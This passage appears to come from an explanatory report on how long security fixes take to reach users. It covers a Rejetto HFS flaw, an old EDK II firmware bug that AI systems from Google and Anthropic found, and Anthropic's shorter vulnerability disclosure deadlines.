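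eSecurity Planet's *Rejetto HFS CVE-2026-61500 Under Active Exploitation* (2026) advised administrators on 6 October to fix the flaw in Rejetto HFS by installing version 3.2.1 or later. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 30 November, according to iFynx's *Rejetto HFS and TYPO3 Flaws Exploited* (2026). An administrator who waited for that listing before updating would have left the server vulnerable for two months after the first known attacks.

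The last steps can be slow, as they were for a flaw in the server firmware code EDK II. Most hardware makers use this open-source code in their firmware, the software that starts a computer before its operating system loads. An attacker who could reach a server over the network as it started might take control of it. The table combines dates from The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) and AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026).

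| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2008 | The mistake enters the code |
| May 2026 | Google's AI system finds it |
| Early September | An unreleased Anthropic model finds it independently |
| 15 October | EDK II's maintainers merge a fix |
| 22 October | They publish an advisory rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10 |
| 11–13 November | The server maker HPE dates its first fixed firmware |

About five months passed between Google's discovery and the fix. Google may have spent some of that time investigating, but the affected part of EDK II had also lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Writing the patch was probably not the hardest step, since Anthropic's model produced one, along with tests and versions for older releases. The company's researchers checked them before sending the fix to the maintainers.

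The fix in EDK II didn't protect any server by itself. Each manufacturer has to add it to the firmware for each of its models, then test and release the update, and customers have to install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026), published on 30 November, warned that this could take months. HPE had only just released its fixed firmware six months after Google found the flaw, so the delay was already at least as long as the head start that Epoch AI estimates defenders have. Nobody had reported an attack by 2 December, according to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026).

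### Shorter deadlines

Security researchers commonly give a supplier a deadline to fix a flaw, after which they publish it whether or not a fix exists. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity and 45 for all others. The change applies to reports Anthropic sends from 1 January 2027.

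Anthropic argues that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret for 90 days protects users less than it used to. The firmware flaw fits this argument, since two companies found it independently within about four months. VulnCheck's figures, which show duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rising from two to 1,670 in two months, may fit it too, though such a sudden jump probably also reflects a change in record-keeping.

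Anthropic acknowledges that a shorter deadline doesn't give maintainers more time to write fixes. It promises to send patches where possible and to agree on a pace before sending many reports to one project. The new deadlines don't apply to unreviewed reports from its scanner, like those radare2 received. For software that is hard to update, Anthropic says it will work out a schedule with the supplier.

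Anthropic will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, instead of 45. That is still more cautious than Depthfirst was with NGINX Rift, when it released working attack code on the same day as the fix. But 30 days is short for firmware. Anthropic published its account of the EDK II flaw 46 days after the maintainers merged the fix. With a 30-day wait, it could have published on 14 November. The last of HPE's first fixed versions is dated one day earlier.
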